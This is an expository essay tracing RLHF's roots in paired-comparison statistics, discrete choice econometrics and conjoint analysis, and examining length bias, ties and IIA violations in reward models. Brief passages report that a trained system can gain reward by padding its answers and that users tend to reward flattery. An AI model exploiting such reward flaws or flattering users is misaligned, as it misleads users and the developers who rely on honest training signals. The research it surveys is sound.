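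The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the system made substantial progress on most of the seven games but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than ordinary reinforcement learning because people gave it credit for getting closer to other cars before it could pass them. The researchers answered all 900 comparisons used for the backflip.

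People also had to keep making judgements throughout training, because the policy kept producing behaviour that nobody had judged. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. A conjoint survey, by contrast, can end before the manager uses the results.

### Whom Christiano and colleagues credit

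"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" credits its formula for predicting preferences to Bradley and Terry, and to a choice rule named after Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard. It also compares the formula to Arpad Elo's chess ratings, in which the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. Its references include no work from marketing or recommender systems, and none by Thurstone or McFadden. They do include Brochu, but for a later paper on animation.

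The best-documented connection to recommender systems is therefore indirect. Viappiani and Boutilier influenced APRIL, which influenced Christiano and colleagues. But Christiano and colleagues didn't adopt APRIL's rule for choosing questions. They trained three networks on different samples of the answers and asked about the clips on which the networks' predictions disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation and found that it sometimes made results worse. They wrote that they would ideally choose questions by the expected value of the information, citing APRIL, but left this for future work. Their rule is closer to the uncertainty-based rule that had done badly in the image-tuning study.

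Christiano and colleagues name a second predecessor, saying that their way of asking people questions "closely follows" a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, which also used comparisons of short stretches of behaviour. APRIL's conclusion had suggested learning from fragments too, but they credit Wilson's group for the comparison model. Wilson's group assumed that the reward measured how close a behaviour was to an unknown target and that the system could be reset to any starting point. They tested the method only with simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues couldn't reset theirs this way, so their two clips usually began in different situations. A person might then prefer a clip because the robot was already upright at the start, not because of anything it did. In a conjoint survey, the researcher would try to prevent this by balancing the starting points across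 the questions.

A method closer to conjoint analysis appeared in robotics in the same year. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues asked people to compare two simulated drives and learned weights for features such as keeping to the lane, holding a steady speed and avoiding other cars. Their program designed each pair of drives to rule out as many of the remaining possible weights as it could. The adaptive conjoint methods that Viappiani and Boutilier had contrasted with their own have the same aim, but this isn't evidence that Sadigh and colleagues borrowed from them. Christiano and colleagues don't cite the robotics work, so it is a parallel development to theirs.

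### Bus engines and inverse reinforcement learning

Economists could also infer what someone values from a series of decisions. In 1987 John Rust studied how Harold Zurcher, who ran bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace an engine. An old engine costs more to maintain, but a new one is expensive, and replacing an engine now affects costs in later months.

Rust extended McFadden's model to decisions with consequences. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in situation s. It is the immediate payoff plus the expected value of the situation that follows, discounted because it lies in the future. With the same extreme-value noise as in McFadden's model, the chance of choosing a is

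exp(Q(s, a)) divided by the sum of exp(Q(s, b)) over all the available actions b.

Zurcher could either keep the engine or replace it, so the probability of his choice follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with future costs included in each option's score. Rust looked for the costs that made Zurcher's actual decisions most probable.

Inverse reinforcement learning addresses the same problem. When the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed it under that name in 1998, he acknowledged that econometricians had already studied it as the structural estimation of Markov decision processes, which are models of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. The debt to econometrics is less explicit for the methods. Andrew Ng and Russell's algorithms of 2000 searched for rewards that would make the observed behaviour optimal, without Rust's model of noise. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived a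 similar exponential formula from a different principle, that of assuming no more about people's behaviour than the data required.

This line of work developed alongside RLHF more than it led to it. Christiano and colleagues cite Ng and Russell's algorithms as an option when people can demonstrate a task. They turned to comparisons because people can't demonstrate how to control a robot with many joints and a non-human body, but can recognise when it moves well.

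### Three histories of the same method

In a 2023 paper on the history and risks of RLHF, Nathan Lambert, Thomas Gilbert and Tom Zick emphasise utility theory and optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal. Their account explains why developers expect a single number to represent what people want and why they build systems to maximise it. It explains less well why the number comes from comparisons, or why the program chooses which comparisons to ask for. Those ideas came from the work on paired comparisons, image tuning and recommendation.

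*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* instead traces a line from McFadden through Rust to methods that learn rewards. The same choice formula appears at each stage, so the account holds up mathematically. It is weaker as a history of influence, because Christiano and colleagues took the formula from statistics and psychology and cited neither McFadden nor Rust. McFadden's documented influence reached APRIL through Brochu and colleagues, but APRIL did not keep the random utility model. It fitted its weights with the method from search engines, which has no formula for the probability of each answer.

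Researchers on the route through APRIL openly built on work in graphics, recommendation and search, so Stanford's course on preference learning goes too far there in teaching that each subfield largely reinvented the methods. Reinvention is more plausible for marketing and RLHF, since Christiano and colleagues cite no conjoint research even though they fit the same kind of choice model. But they took the formula from Bradley and Terry, so it is better described as coming from a common source than as reinvented.

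## What changed when the method moved to language models?

The robots and game-playing systems of 2017 learned from clips that people could judge in a few seconds. A chatbot's answer takes longer to read, and it may be better than another answer in one respect and worse in another. When researchers at OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019, they kept the sequence of comparing, fitting and training but changed what annotators saw and how they replied. The answers being compared still came from the system itself, so nobody planned how they would differ. This is a serious problem with text because good answers are often also long, which makes it hard to tell whether annotators chose an answer for its quality or its length.

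### From the best of four to full rankings

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues started from GPT-2, an early language model, and asked annotators to pick the best of four texts. Their reward model calculated the chance of each choice with Luce's rule, as conjoint researchers do when a respondent chooses among four laptops. They showed four texts at once so that the annotator had to read the prompt only once. They had also tried asking for scores, but people found it hard to give consistent numbers.

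After 5,000 such choices, the system could continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's at least 86 per cent of the time. Summaries were harder, and after 60,000 choices the system mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Annotators preferred these summaries to human-written ones, perhaps because some annotators checked accuracy by looking for copied sentences. The researchers agreed with one another on the best text about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, but they agreed with the annotators on only 46 per cent of summaries of Reddit posts and 38 per cent of the cheerful texts.

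In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) supervised their annotators more closely, training them, discussing hard cases with them in a chat room and dismissing the worst performers. Annotators compared pairs of summaries on a nine-point confidence scale, but the reward model learned only which summary they preferred. Annotators now agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. Random guessing would give 50 per cent agreement. People preferred the summaries of a small system trained this way to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a system ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

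For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine answers at once, which gave six to 36 pairs per ranking. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together, the reward model overfitted, meaning it matched its training data closely but predicted new choices poorly. Processing all the pairs from a ranking together solved the problem. Annotators agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. The reward model predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by annotators who had supplied its training data and 69.6 per cent of choices by others.

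### Training without a separate reward model

RLHF was by then a complicated procedure, with several large models running at once. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers could fit the comparisons with the language model alone. Their derivation starts from the ideal solution to the RLHF problem, in which the trained system gives an answer y the probability

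p(y) = p0(y) × exp(r(y)/τ) / Z.

As before, τ is the weight of the penalty. The starting model's probability is p0(y), the reward score is r(y), and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Z is a sum over every possible answer, so it is too expensive to calculate. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = τ × log(p(y)/p0(y)) + τ × log Z.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and Z is the same for two answers to the same question, so it cancels:

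r(A) − r(B) = τ × log(p(A)/p0(A)) − τ × log(p(B)/p0(B)).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this difference into the usual loss, −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), and adjusts the language model to reduce that loss. The earlier example had two equally likely answers, a score gap of 1 and τ at 0.5. In that case, DPO reaches the same solution as RLHF when the language model gives the answers probabilities of 88 and 12 per cent, because 0.5 × log(0.88/0.12) is about 1, which matches the score gap.

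In tests with language models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat standard RLHF on sentiment, summaries and dialogue. It still relies on the Bradley-Terry model, so any flaw in that model or in the comparisons affects DPO too. It also usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had found that collecting new judgements during training helped with summaries. Annotators preferred the system trained that way 71 per cent of the time.

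### What the annotation task left out

An annotator's screen looks much like a question in a survey about laptops. In both, a person sees a few complete options and chooses one, but the two tasks are prepared very differently.

| | Choice-based conjoint survey | Comparisons for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| How the options come to differ | The researcher varies a few named features independently | A language model writes several answers to one prompt |
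| What each person judges | A series of products described by the same features | Answers to many unrelated prompts |
| What the fitting does with the person's identity | Often estimates separate part-worths | Usually ignores it |
| What people can do if every option is bad | Often choose "none", which gets its own score | Rank the bad answers anyway |

Both answers usually come from the same model, so they may be nearly equal in quality. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that most pairs show only a weak preference. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement fell to about 65 per cent when both summaries came from the same trained system. A survey designer would avoid so many uninformative questions, but developers have a good reason to ask them. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF book, Lambert explains that comparisons work best when the answers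 come from the model in training or a closely related one, because the reward model will have to score such answers.

Developers also largely stopped repeating questions. To save money, InstructGPT's developers had only one contractor judge each comparison in most cases. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority view of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent, but they usually preferred to spend the money on new comparisons. They did include summaries from the same two sources in most batches, to check whether the annotators' standards were drifting. Such checks are hard to assess in other projects. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick note in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) that developers sometimes adjust for differences between annotators but don't always document how.

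Researchers have handled ties differently. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged annotators to mark ties, then dropped them from the training data. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, and reduced each rating to a choice between the two answers. Dropping ties can make a trivial difference look large. If 90 of 100 annotators call two answers equal, 8 prefer the first and 2 prefer the second, then dropping the ties leaves a split of 80 per cent to 20 in favour of the first. The reward model would learn a gap of 1.4 between the two answers' scores.

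By 1970, statisticians had models that allowed for ties. In one of them, the chance of choosing A is σ(d − t) and the chance of choosing B is σ(−d − t), where d is A's score minus B's and t is a threshold. The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With t at 0.5 and two equally good answers, people choose each answer 38 per cent of the time and call a tie 24 per cent of the time. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) eventually brought such models into DPO.

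A tie doesn't show whether both answers are good or both are bad. InstructGPT's annotators could skip a task if the prompt was unclear, but skipping only removed the task from the data. Ouyang and colleagues also shifted the reward model's scores so that answers written by annotators averaged zero. A negative score therefore places an answer below that average, but doesn't show that it is worse than no answer. In a conjoint survey with a "none" option, a score below "none" does show that the respondent would rather choose nothing.

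### How length earns credit

Suppose annotators care only about accuracy and choose the more accurate of two answers 88 per cent of the time. The reward model can't check facts, but it can detect signs of accuracy, such as precise dates. These signs point to the more accurate answer in 80 of every 100 pairs. The longer answer is also the more accurate one in 80 of every 100 pairs, and whether length is misleading in a given pair is independent of whether the other signs are.

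Both clues then point to the more accurate answer in 64 pairs and to the less accurate one in 4. Across these 68 pairs, annotators choose the answer that both clues favour just under 84 per cent of the time, which implies a gap of 1.6 between the two answers' scores. In the other 32 pairs the clues conflict. Each clue points to the more accurate answer in half of these pairs, and annotators choose the longer answer half the time, which implies a gap of zero. The only scores that fit both gaps are 0.8 for signs of accuracy and 0.8 for length, even though nobody values length.

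If the developer could balance the pairs so that the longer answer was more accurate only half the time, length would get a weight of zero. The signs of accuracy would get a weight of 1.0, because annotators would choose the answer with stronger signs of accuracy 73 per cent of the time.

Giving credit for length helps the reward model when it only predicts choices between ordinary answers, because a longer answer in this example is more likely to be accurate. The credit becomes an error when a training program acts on it, because the system can then add padding and gain 0.8 without being any more accurate.

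### How large the bias is

Stiennon and colleagues anticipated the problem and used only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens (words or word fragments). Their reward model was still biased towards longer summaries. They asked annotators to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. It did so for 82.8 per cent of all edits, close to the 84.1 per cent for a separate group of people. For edits that shortened the summary, the figures were 62.6 per cent for the reward model and 76.4 per cent for people. Length explained only part of the system's success, though. Adjusting for it reduced how often people preferred the system's summaries to human-written ones by roughly five percentage points, to about 65 per cent.

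Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the effect in three sets of comparisons, using a language model with 7 billion parameters:

| | General questions, judged by people | Technical questions, judged by votes | Dialogue, with automatically generated preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
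| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 and 230 | 203 and 257 | 59 and 94 |
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On the general questions, people favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward model amplified this preference, and its scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues found that the model gave similar scores to both answers in most pairs. When the scores were far apart, the longer answer usually had the higher one, whether or not people had preferred it.

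They then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On the three datasets, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56, 59 and 64 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 58, 58 and 63 per cent for ordinary RLHF. The judges may have had a length bias, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model did much worse on the first and third datasets, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained system's.

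Singhal and colleagues also tried to balance length as a conjoint design would, but after the data had been collected, by deleting pairs until longer answers won as often as shorter ones. This worked well on the technical questions. The trained system wrote shorter answers than the original model, and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF 57 per cent of the time. On the general questions, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. On the dialogue data, the correlation with length stayed at 0.62 despite the balancing. Deleting pairs leaves less data to learn from, whereas a survey designer would have created the missing combinations. Systems trained with DPO instead of RLHF also tend to write longer answers.

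People's ratings also vary with an answer's length and formatting. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed ratings, from 1 to 100, of 29,347 answers by 21 language models in the PRISM collection. It compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where the answer appeared on the screen. Answers one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher, and those with one standard deviation more lists and headings were rated 1.93 points higher. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with ratings 2.14 points lower. When people compared two answers from the same model later in a conversation, the difference for length was smaller, at 1.84 points.

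### Features return

These weights resemble part-worths, but Chen and colleagues measured the features after the models had written the answers. One of their measures of informativeness counts numbers and capitalised words, a crude stand-in for facts. The weight on length may therefore include the effect of information that the other measures miss, as it did in the example with accuracy. Participants in PRISM perceived longer answers as more factual, though nobody checked whether those answers were.

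Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, uses a similar regression to rank chatbots. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots, and the site fits a Bradley-Terry strength for each. In 2024 it added a style adjustment, which can be written as

log odds of choosing A = strength of A − strength of B + the sum of (weight × difference in feature).

The features are length and the use of headings, bold type and lists. Length had by far the largest weight. The adjusted ranking estimates how the chatbots would compare if their answers had the same style. A chatbot whose answers are long because they contain more information will lose some credit it deserves, which is also a limitation of Chen and colleagues' analysis.

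Another approach is to ask annotators about each quality separately. InstructGPT's annotators answered eleven yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice, but the reward model learned only from their overall rankings. Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators agreed with each other 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, but only 61.7 per cent when they gave one overall preference. Separate scores also let developers decide how much safety should count, instead of leaving that trade-off to each annotator.

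Some researchers build the whole reward model from named features. In 2023 Dongyoung Go and colleagues had a language model score answers on qualities such as factuality and readability, then used logistic regression to estimate how much each quality contributed to people's choices. This is very close to a conjoint model, except that a language model supplies the feature levels. In 2025 Rajiv Movva and colleagues instead found the features in the data. They used a neural network to identify recurring differences between the answers in each pair, described these in words, and estimated which ones predicted people's choices.

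The return of features doesn't seem to have come from marketing. Stiennon and colleagues credit their reward model to research on ranking search results, including Joachims's work on clicks. Chen and colleagues credit judgement analysis, a branch of psychology that estimates how much weight people give to different cues. Neither group mentions conjoint analysis in its account of earlier work. Most researchers who do cite it come from survey research and study AI products rather than train AI systems. Brauner, for instance, cites a conjoint study of which interfaces people prefer for generative AI.

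### Human comparisons in late 2026

Textbooks still teach the 2022 form of the method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents comparisons, a reward model and a penalised policy as the standard procedure. In practice, human comparisons are now one of several sources of feedback, and an expensive one. Lambert says a typical contract with a data company lasts about six weeks, and a fairly small one costs around $500,000. Developers throw out much of the early data because of quality problems. Companies also ask ordinary users to compare two answers or give a thumbs up or down, although users tend to reward flattery.

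Many teams new to RLHF avoid the expense of human judgments by using AI judges, which are language models that compare answers. Rafailov and colleagues describe an early version in which people write only a rubric, a set of criteria in plain language, and a language model uses it to label the pairs. The rubric states what should count, like the list of features in a conjoint survey, but the judge may still respond to other things. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges favour longer answers too. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies that build the latest models knows how much of the preference data behind them comes from people rather than AI.

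When a program can check the answers, developers don't need a judge. They label a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. Developers can also create pairs that differ in a feature they choose. In Lambert's example, the user wants a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer asks a language model for the poem once with this requirement and once without it, then marks the first version as better. Like the designer of a conjoint survey, the developer decides in advance which feature should differ, although the rest of the poem changes as well.

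## What goes wrong when people do not choose as the formula assumes?

Economists, psychologists and marketers had recorded people choosing in ways that the logistic formula rules out long before anyone trained a reward model. Some of these violations occur only when people choose among three or more options, so developers who show annotators two answers at a time largely avoid them. Others also occur when people choose between two options.

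### The car and the two buses

The formula implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Write P(x | M) for the chance that someone chooses x from the menu M. IIA requires that, for any two options x and y and any two menus M and N that contain both,

P(x | M) / P(y | M) = P(x | N) / P(y | N).

Luce's rule guarantees this, because the total for the menu cancels.

In *Nested logit*, a lecture for transport students, Bierlaire supposes that a car and a red bus take equally long and that travellers care only about travel time. Half of them drive. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one. All three options now have the same value, so the formula gives each of them a third of the travellers, which means that a third of the drivers would switch to a bus. But the drivers have no reason to switch, so the sensible forecast is 50 per cent for the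 car and 25 per cent for each bus.

Debreu had made the same objection in 1960, in a review of Luce's book, using music instead of buses. A listener can choose a Debussy quartet or either of two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors. If the listener picks the Debussy 60 per cent of the time against either recording alone, Luce's rule gives it a 3/(3 + 2 + 2), or 43 per cent, chance when all three are on offer. The rule therefore predicts that adding the second recording would make the listener choose Beethoven more often than Debussy.

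The mistake comes from the assumption that every option has its own independent noise. Someone who feels like taking the bus this morning will feel that way whatever its colour, so the two buses share most of their noise. According to the manual for the statistics program Stata, among random utility models of this kind, only those with independent errors have the IIA property.

### Decoys, compromises and circles

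Psychologists call the bus problem a similarity effect, because a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles. In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that a new option can instead increase the share of an existing one, if it is clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than that option's rival. This is called the attraction effect, and the inferior option is called a decoy. In a 1992 demonstration, Itamar Simonson and the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people a choice of $6 or an elegant pen, and 36 per cent took the pen. When they added a less attractive pen, only 2 per cent took it, but the share taking the elegant pen rose to 46 per cent.

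Simonson and Tversky also demonstrated the compromise effect. People who could choose between a $170 camera and a $240 camera split evenly. When a $470 camera was also available, 57 per cent chose the $240 camera and only 22 per cent chose the $170 one. Under IIA, the two cheaper cameras would have remained equally popular.

Tversky had shown in 1969 that people can also be inconsistent when they only ever see pairs. He used five gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Neighbouring gambles differed by 25 cents and one chance in 24. That difference in odds was hard to see on a wheel of fortune, so people tended to choose the larger prize. The difference in odds between the first and last gambles was obvious, and there the same people tended to choose the better odds. Their choices therefore formed a circle, which no set of scores can reproduce.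 Tversky had picked the eight participants from 18 students because they seemed likely to behave this way, so the experiment does not show that such circles are common.

An annotator's preferences among chatbot answers could also be circular. If each answer in a series is slightly friendlier and slightly less accurate than the one before, the annotator may choose the friendlier of any two neighbouring answers but still prefer the first answer to the last.

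### How economists repaired the formula

Economists had three main repairs for the bus problem, and all of them let similar options share noise.

Nested logit puts similar options in a group, or nest. Moshe Ben-Akiva worked on this idea for travel forecasts in 1973. If the two buses have the values u1 and u2, the value of the whole nest is

λ × log(exp(u1/λ) + exp(u2/λ)),

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the buses become more alike. With equal values all round, the car's share is 1/(1 + 2^λ). That is 33 per cent if λ is 1, which is the original formula, 41 per cent if λ is 0.5, and close to 50 per cent if λ is close to 0. Researchers can estimate λ from people's choices, but they have to decide for themselves which options belong together.

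Probit uses normal noise and allows it to be correlated between options. Thurstone's full law of 1927 already had a term for this correlation, which the simpler Case V leaves out. If the noise for the two buses has a correlation of 0.8, the car keeps 43 per cent of the travellers. However, the probabilities for large menus involve integrals with no simple solution. Train writes in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* that researchers use simulation because computers cannot integrate, and he credits it with most of the recent advances in the field.

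Mixed logit keeps the logistic formula for each person but lets people's values differ. Suppose the car is worth 2 more than a bus to half the travellers and 2 less to the other half. With one bus, half of all travellers drive. With two buses, the formula predicts that 79 per cent of the car lovers and 6 per cent of the bus lovers drive, or 43 per cent overall. The population therefore violates IIA even though each traveller obeys it. McFadden and Train proved in 2000 that a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired. Conjoint researchers who estimate part-worths for each respondent already let values differ, so they avoid much of the error of imposing IIA on the population.

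However, none of these models can explain the decoy effect. If the elegant pen has the highest value plus noise among three options, it also has the highest among the original two. Adding an option therefore can't raise another option's share in a random utility model, whatever the distribution of the noise. To explain the pen choices, a model has to let the value people place on an option depend on which other options are available.

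### Near-identical paths

Robots often infer what people want from movements people demonstrate. The usual model gives each possible path a probability proportional to exp(reward), which is Luce's rule with paths as the options. Countless paths barely differ from one another, so the red bus/blue bus problem is hard to avoid.

In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) measured the effect with paths around an obstacle on a grid. Of 40 people who saw one good path on the left and one on the right, 19 chose the left. Another 37 people saw the same paths plus two more on the right, equally long and similar to the original right-hand path. The standard model predicted that the left path's share would fall from 47.5 to 23 per cent, but 15 of the 37 people (41 per cent) chose it.

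Their own model divides each path's weight by a measure of how many similar paths surround it. It predicted that the share would stay at 47.5 per cent, and the group was so small that the result is compatible with that prediction. A nested logit would give exactly 41 per cent with λ at about 0.24, but it could match any share between the two predictions if λ were free to vary.

The same error distorts what a robot learns. When a demonstrated path has many near-duplicates, the standard model treats it as weak evidence, because so many alternatives were about as good. When a path has few neighbours, the model learns too much from it. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, in one task while keeping it away from a laptop. The program couldn't list every path the arm might have taken, so it compared each demonstration with a random sample of them. In the laptop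 task, with samples of up to 100 paths, the new model's conclusions from a single demonstration varied less from sample to sample than the standard model's did. With 300 or more paths the advantage disappeared, and when the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the standard model was more consistent.

Bobu and colleagues cite Debreu's review and Ben-Akiva's 1973 work, so the influence of economics is documented in this case, even though robotics researchers took up Debreu's objection 60 years after he raised it.

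### Four answers instead of two

Near-duplicates are even more common in text than among roads, since people can word almost any answer in many ways. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) suppose that 60 per cent of people prefer one kind of answer and 40 per cent another. An annotator picks the best of three answers, two of which are interchangeable and of the popular kind. The majority splits its votes between those two, so the three answers win 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the time. To reproduce these shares, Luce's rule has to score the unpopular kind higher, by log(0.4/0.3), or 0.29. Those scores wrongly predict that most people would choose the unpopular kind when offered one answer of each. Debreu's calculation went the other way, from scores that fit the pairs to the wrong shares for a menu of three.

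The damage depends on what the starting model tends to write. Xu and colleagues prove when the more popular of two kinds of answer gets the higher score, assuming unlimited data. If the model writes the popular kind 80 per cent of the time and annotators pick the best of four answers, that kind scores higher only if more than 66 per cent of people prefer it. With pairs, any majority is enough. A starting model that already writes mostly what the majority prefers makes the problem worse, because more of the answers annotators choose from are interchangeable copies of the popular one.

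They also trained real reward models, using the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who were instructed to look for a concise answer 30 per cent of the time and an informative one 70 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on 800 comparisons between two answers agreed with about 70 per cent of new choices, which was close to the maximum possible. When each of the 800 comparisons instead offered one short answer and three informative ones, agreement fell below 50 per cent, and the reward model usually scored the short answer higher. Because the sets of answers were deliberately lopsided and the annotators were simulated, the experiment shows that the failure can happen in a full-size reward model, but not how often it does.

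The number of answers on the menu matters, and so does what the annotator reports about them. The table gives the ideal score gap for the experiment's menus, assuming that 70 per cent of annotators prefer informative answers and have no preference among the three.

| What annotators do | What the developer fits | Resulting scores |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between one short and one informative answer | Bradley-Terry formula | Informative answers 0.85 higher |
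| Pick the best of four | Luce's rule | Short answer 0.25 higher |
| Pick the best of four | Bradley-Terry formula, with the winner beating each of the other three | Short answer 0.25 higher |
| Rank all four | Bradley-Terry formula, on every pair in the ranking | Informative answers 0.85 higher |

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting a choice from a longer menu into pairs might help, but warn that it may have other flaws. The third row shows one of them: a win for the short answer counts as three victories over informative answers, while a win for an informative answer counts as only one victory over the short answer. Rankings avoid this problem, so the InstructGPT method of ranking several answers and splitting the ranking into pairs was safe in this respect. The 2019 experiments of Ziegler and colleagues used the risky format, in which people chose the best of four texts, with Luce's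 rule. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the same formula as a reward model, so it behaves like one in every row.

Two other training methods go wrong even with pairs. Inclusive learning is meant to reflect the whole range of opinion. It trains the language model so that the odds of producing one text rather than another match the odds that people choose it. Suppose the majority's view can take 10 wordings and the minority's 100. If people choose the majority's view over the minority's 60 to 40 in every pair, each majority wording gets 1.5 times the probability of each minority wording. The majority's view then appears only 15/(15 + 100), or 13 per cent, of the time. Sequence likelihood calibration, which pushes the probability of the chosen text above that of the rejected one by a fixed margin, has the same weakness. Xu and colleagues expect both methods to favour long answers, since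 there are more ways to word them. Ordinary RLHF avoids this problem because it multiplies the starting model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the score, and extra wordings divide a view's starting probability into smaller parts without changing the total.

Xu and colleagues cite Luce, McFadden and the economist Kenneth Arrow, but not Debreu or any of the three repairs. They leave designing a better algorithm to future research, although their model of a population with two opposed tastes is an extreme case of mixed logit.

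### Judging a clip by where it leads

The 2017 reward models of Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people judge a clip by the sum of the rewards within it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which this seems wrong. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash. The other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

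They propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from that point on. Suppose every step costs 1 and the goal is five steps away. Two steps towards the goal have a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and two steps away from it have a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the older model predicts an even split. With regret in the logistic formula, 98 per cent of people should choose the clip that approaches the goal. Rust's model of bus maintenance likewise counted future costs in the value of each decision.

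To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game with known payoffs in dollars and asked them to compare short clips of it. They kept 1,812 judgements from 50 people who had understood the game. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the choices people actually made. Regret describes people better, but it leaves most of the variation in their answers unexplained. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is harder outside a simple game.

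This matters less for chatbots, where developers usually treat the whole answer as a single action that ends the task. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that such single-step tasks effectively remove the differences between the two models. For longer tasks, it proposes changing how people judge instead of changing the formula, for example by training them to judge clips by regret or by summed reward. Training made people's answers fit the chosen model better. Rewording the question also helped, but the improvement was significant only for some models in some settings.

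### A better model, a freer curve or no score at all

Psychologists have models that produce decoy effects, but the calculations were too slow for preference learning. In 2024, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate one of these models in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*. The model assumes that people have stable values but perceive them imprecisely. They get a noisy impression of how good each option is, plus noisy comparisons of each feature, such as which hotel is cheaper. They then choose the option that is probably best. A decoy helps the option that beats it on every feature, because those comparisons are evidence that the option is good.

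De Peuter and colleagues tested versions of the model on choices among hotels, cars, rental properties and voting districts. On three of the four datasets, their best version predicted new choices better than the Bradley-Terry formula and two older variants designed for context effects. It lowered the loss by 4 to 6 per cent compared with Bradley-Terry. On the cars, one of the older variants did best. The method needs a list of features for each option and works only for menus of a fixed size. The researchers say they could apply it to chatbot answers described by features, but that it would not account for the work of reading and interpreting the answers.

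A less ambitious remedy is to keep the scores but learn the link function, the curve that turns a gap in scores into the chance of choosing one option over the other. The logistic curve is only one possibility. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) assumes only that the chance rises with the gap, and trains the language model without fixing the curve in advance. Kallus credits the idea to econometrics, where Charles Manski, Stephen Cosslett and others had developed such methods since 1975. Kallus, who works at Netflix and Cornell University, extended them to neural networks.

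In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, Kallus gradually changed the curve so that simulated people hardly responded to small gaps in score but responded strongly to large ones. DPO got worse as the curve moved away from the logistic shape, while the best of the new methods did well throughout. A small trial with the language model Qwen3 gave results in the same direction, though a reward model supplied the preferences. But Kallus's methods still give each answer one score, so even with a flexible curve they can't represent decoy effects or circular preferences.

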